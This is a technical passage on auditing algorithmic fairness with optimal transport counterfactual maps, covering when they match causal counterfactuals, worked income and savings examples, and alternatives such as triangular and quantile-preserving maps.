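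The choice of map can also hide discrimination. Suppose two women have incomes of 1 and 3, two men have the same incomes, and a model accepts the poorer woman and the richer man. The optimal map pairs people with equal incomes, and the decision changes for both women. If a map instead pairs each woman with the man who has the other income, neither decision changes. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, prove that a map with no changed decisions exists whenever the groups have equal acceptance rates, although it may have to split people between several counterparts. They warn that a company could use such a map to make a discriminatory model look fair, and argue that anyone who uses one must be able to justify it.

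Optimal transport is a natural choice because it pairs similar people, but a map computed from a sample covers only the people in that sample. Black and colleagues approximated the map with a neural network, without a guarantee that it would approach the true optimal map as the sample grew. De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes extended the sample's pairing to a continuous map, so an auditor can apply the test to new people. Under certain conditions, their map is guaranteed to approach the true optimal map as the sample grows.

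### When transport maps match causal counterfactuals

One might want a woman's counterpart to show what her data would have been if she had been a man. Changing only the entry for sex is not enough, because sex may have affected her other features. De Lara and colleagues illustrate this with body measurements from 247 men and 260 women. A man who weighs 80 kg and is 190 cm tall would be an unusual woman if only his sex changed. The optimal transport map gives him a counterpart who weighs 59 kg and is 177 cm tall.

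This counterpart is realistic, but it might not be the right one. In causal inference, the answer comes from a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each feature from its causes and from hidden factors specific to the person. One works out the person's hidden factors from their data, changes their sex and recomputes the other features. De Lara and colleagues prove that the optimal transport map gives the same result under these conditions:

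- The model has no causal loops.
- None of the other features influences the protected attribute, and no hidden factor links the two.
- A person's data and protected group determine their hidden factors exactly.
- The causal map is the gradient of a convex function.
- The data in each group have a density and finite variance.

The conditions hold, for example, if the data have densities and being in a different group adds the same amount to everyone's features. The causal map is then a constant shift. De Lara and colleagues compared such a shift with an optimal transport map on law school data, using race, entrance exam scores and earlier grades. The two maps behaved similarly, but the shift gave some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0, and the transport map produced poor counterparts for students with unusual data.

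De Lara and colleagues consider the second condition reasonable for attributes such as race and gender, which usually have no causes in the data. It may fail if an auditor maps refused women onto refused men. Refusal can depend on both sex and hidden factors, so the two may be linked among refused applicants, as income and latitude are in the housing example. An audit should therefore use all applicants, not only the refused ones.

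The fourth condition is more restrictive. Suppose an extra unit of income adds one unit to a man's savings and nothing to a woman's. A woman with income x1 and savings x2, measured from the women's averages, then has the causal counterpart (x1, x2 + x1). This map's matrix, [[1, 0], [1, 1]], is not symmetric, so the map cannot be the optimal transport map. The next table shows how much the choice of map matters if the women's income and savings are independent and follow standard normal distributions.

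| Map from women to men | Counterpart of a woman at (1, 0) | Counterpart of a woman at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Optimal transport | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.45, 1.34) |
| Triangular, income first | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Triangular, savings first | (0.71, 0) | (0.71, 1.41) |

A triangular map matches one feature at a time. With income first, it pairs people by their rank in income, then by their rank in savings among people with the same income. This reproduces the causal map here because income influences savings. The opposite order gives different counterparts.

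*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) compares optimal transport maps with triangular maps and with quantile-preserving maps, which use a common reference distribution to rank the members of both groups. The three agree if there is only one feature, or if the features are independent of one another in each group and in the reference distribution. Otherwise they generally differ.

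Data on the two groups cannot show which map is right, because every map in the table turns the women's distribution into the same men's distribution. De Lara and Ganassali explain that even a randomised trial would not be enough. A trial can show whether a drug works on average, but not whether a particular patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it. Interpreting a transport map causally therefore always requires untestable assumptions about individuals.

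Optimal transport has a further problem when there are more than two protected groups. Causal maps are consistent, so going from group A to B and then to C gives the same counterpart as going straight from A to C. Optimal transport maps are not always consistent. If the maps are affine, for example, their matrices are symmetric, but the product of two symmetric matrices usually is not. In an audit of several ethnic groups, the same person could therefore have different counterparts depending on the route. Triangular and quantile-preserving maps avoid this problem, but the auditor has to choose an order for the features or a reference distribution.
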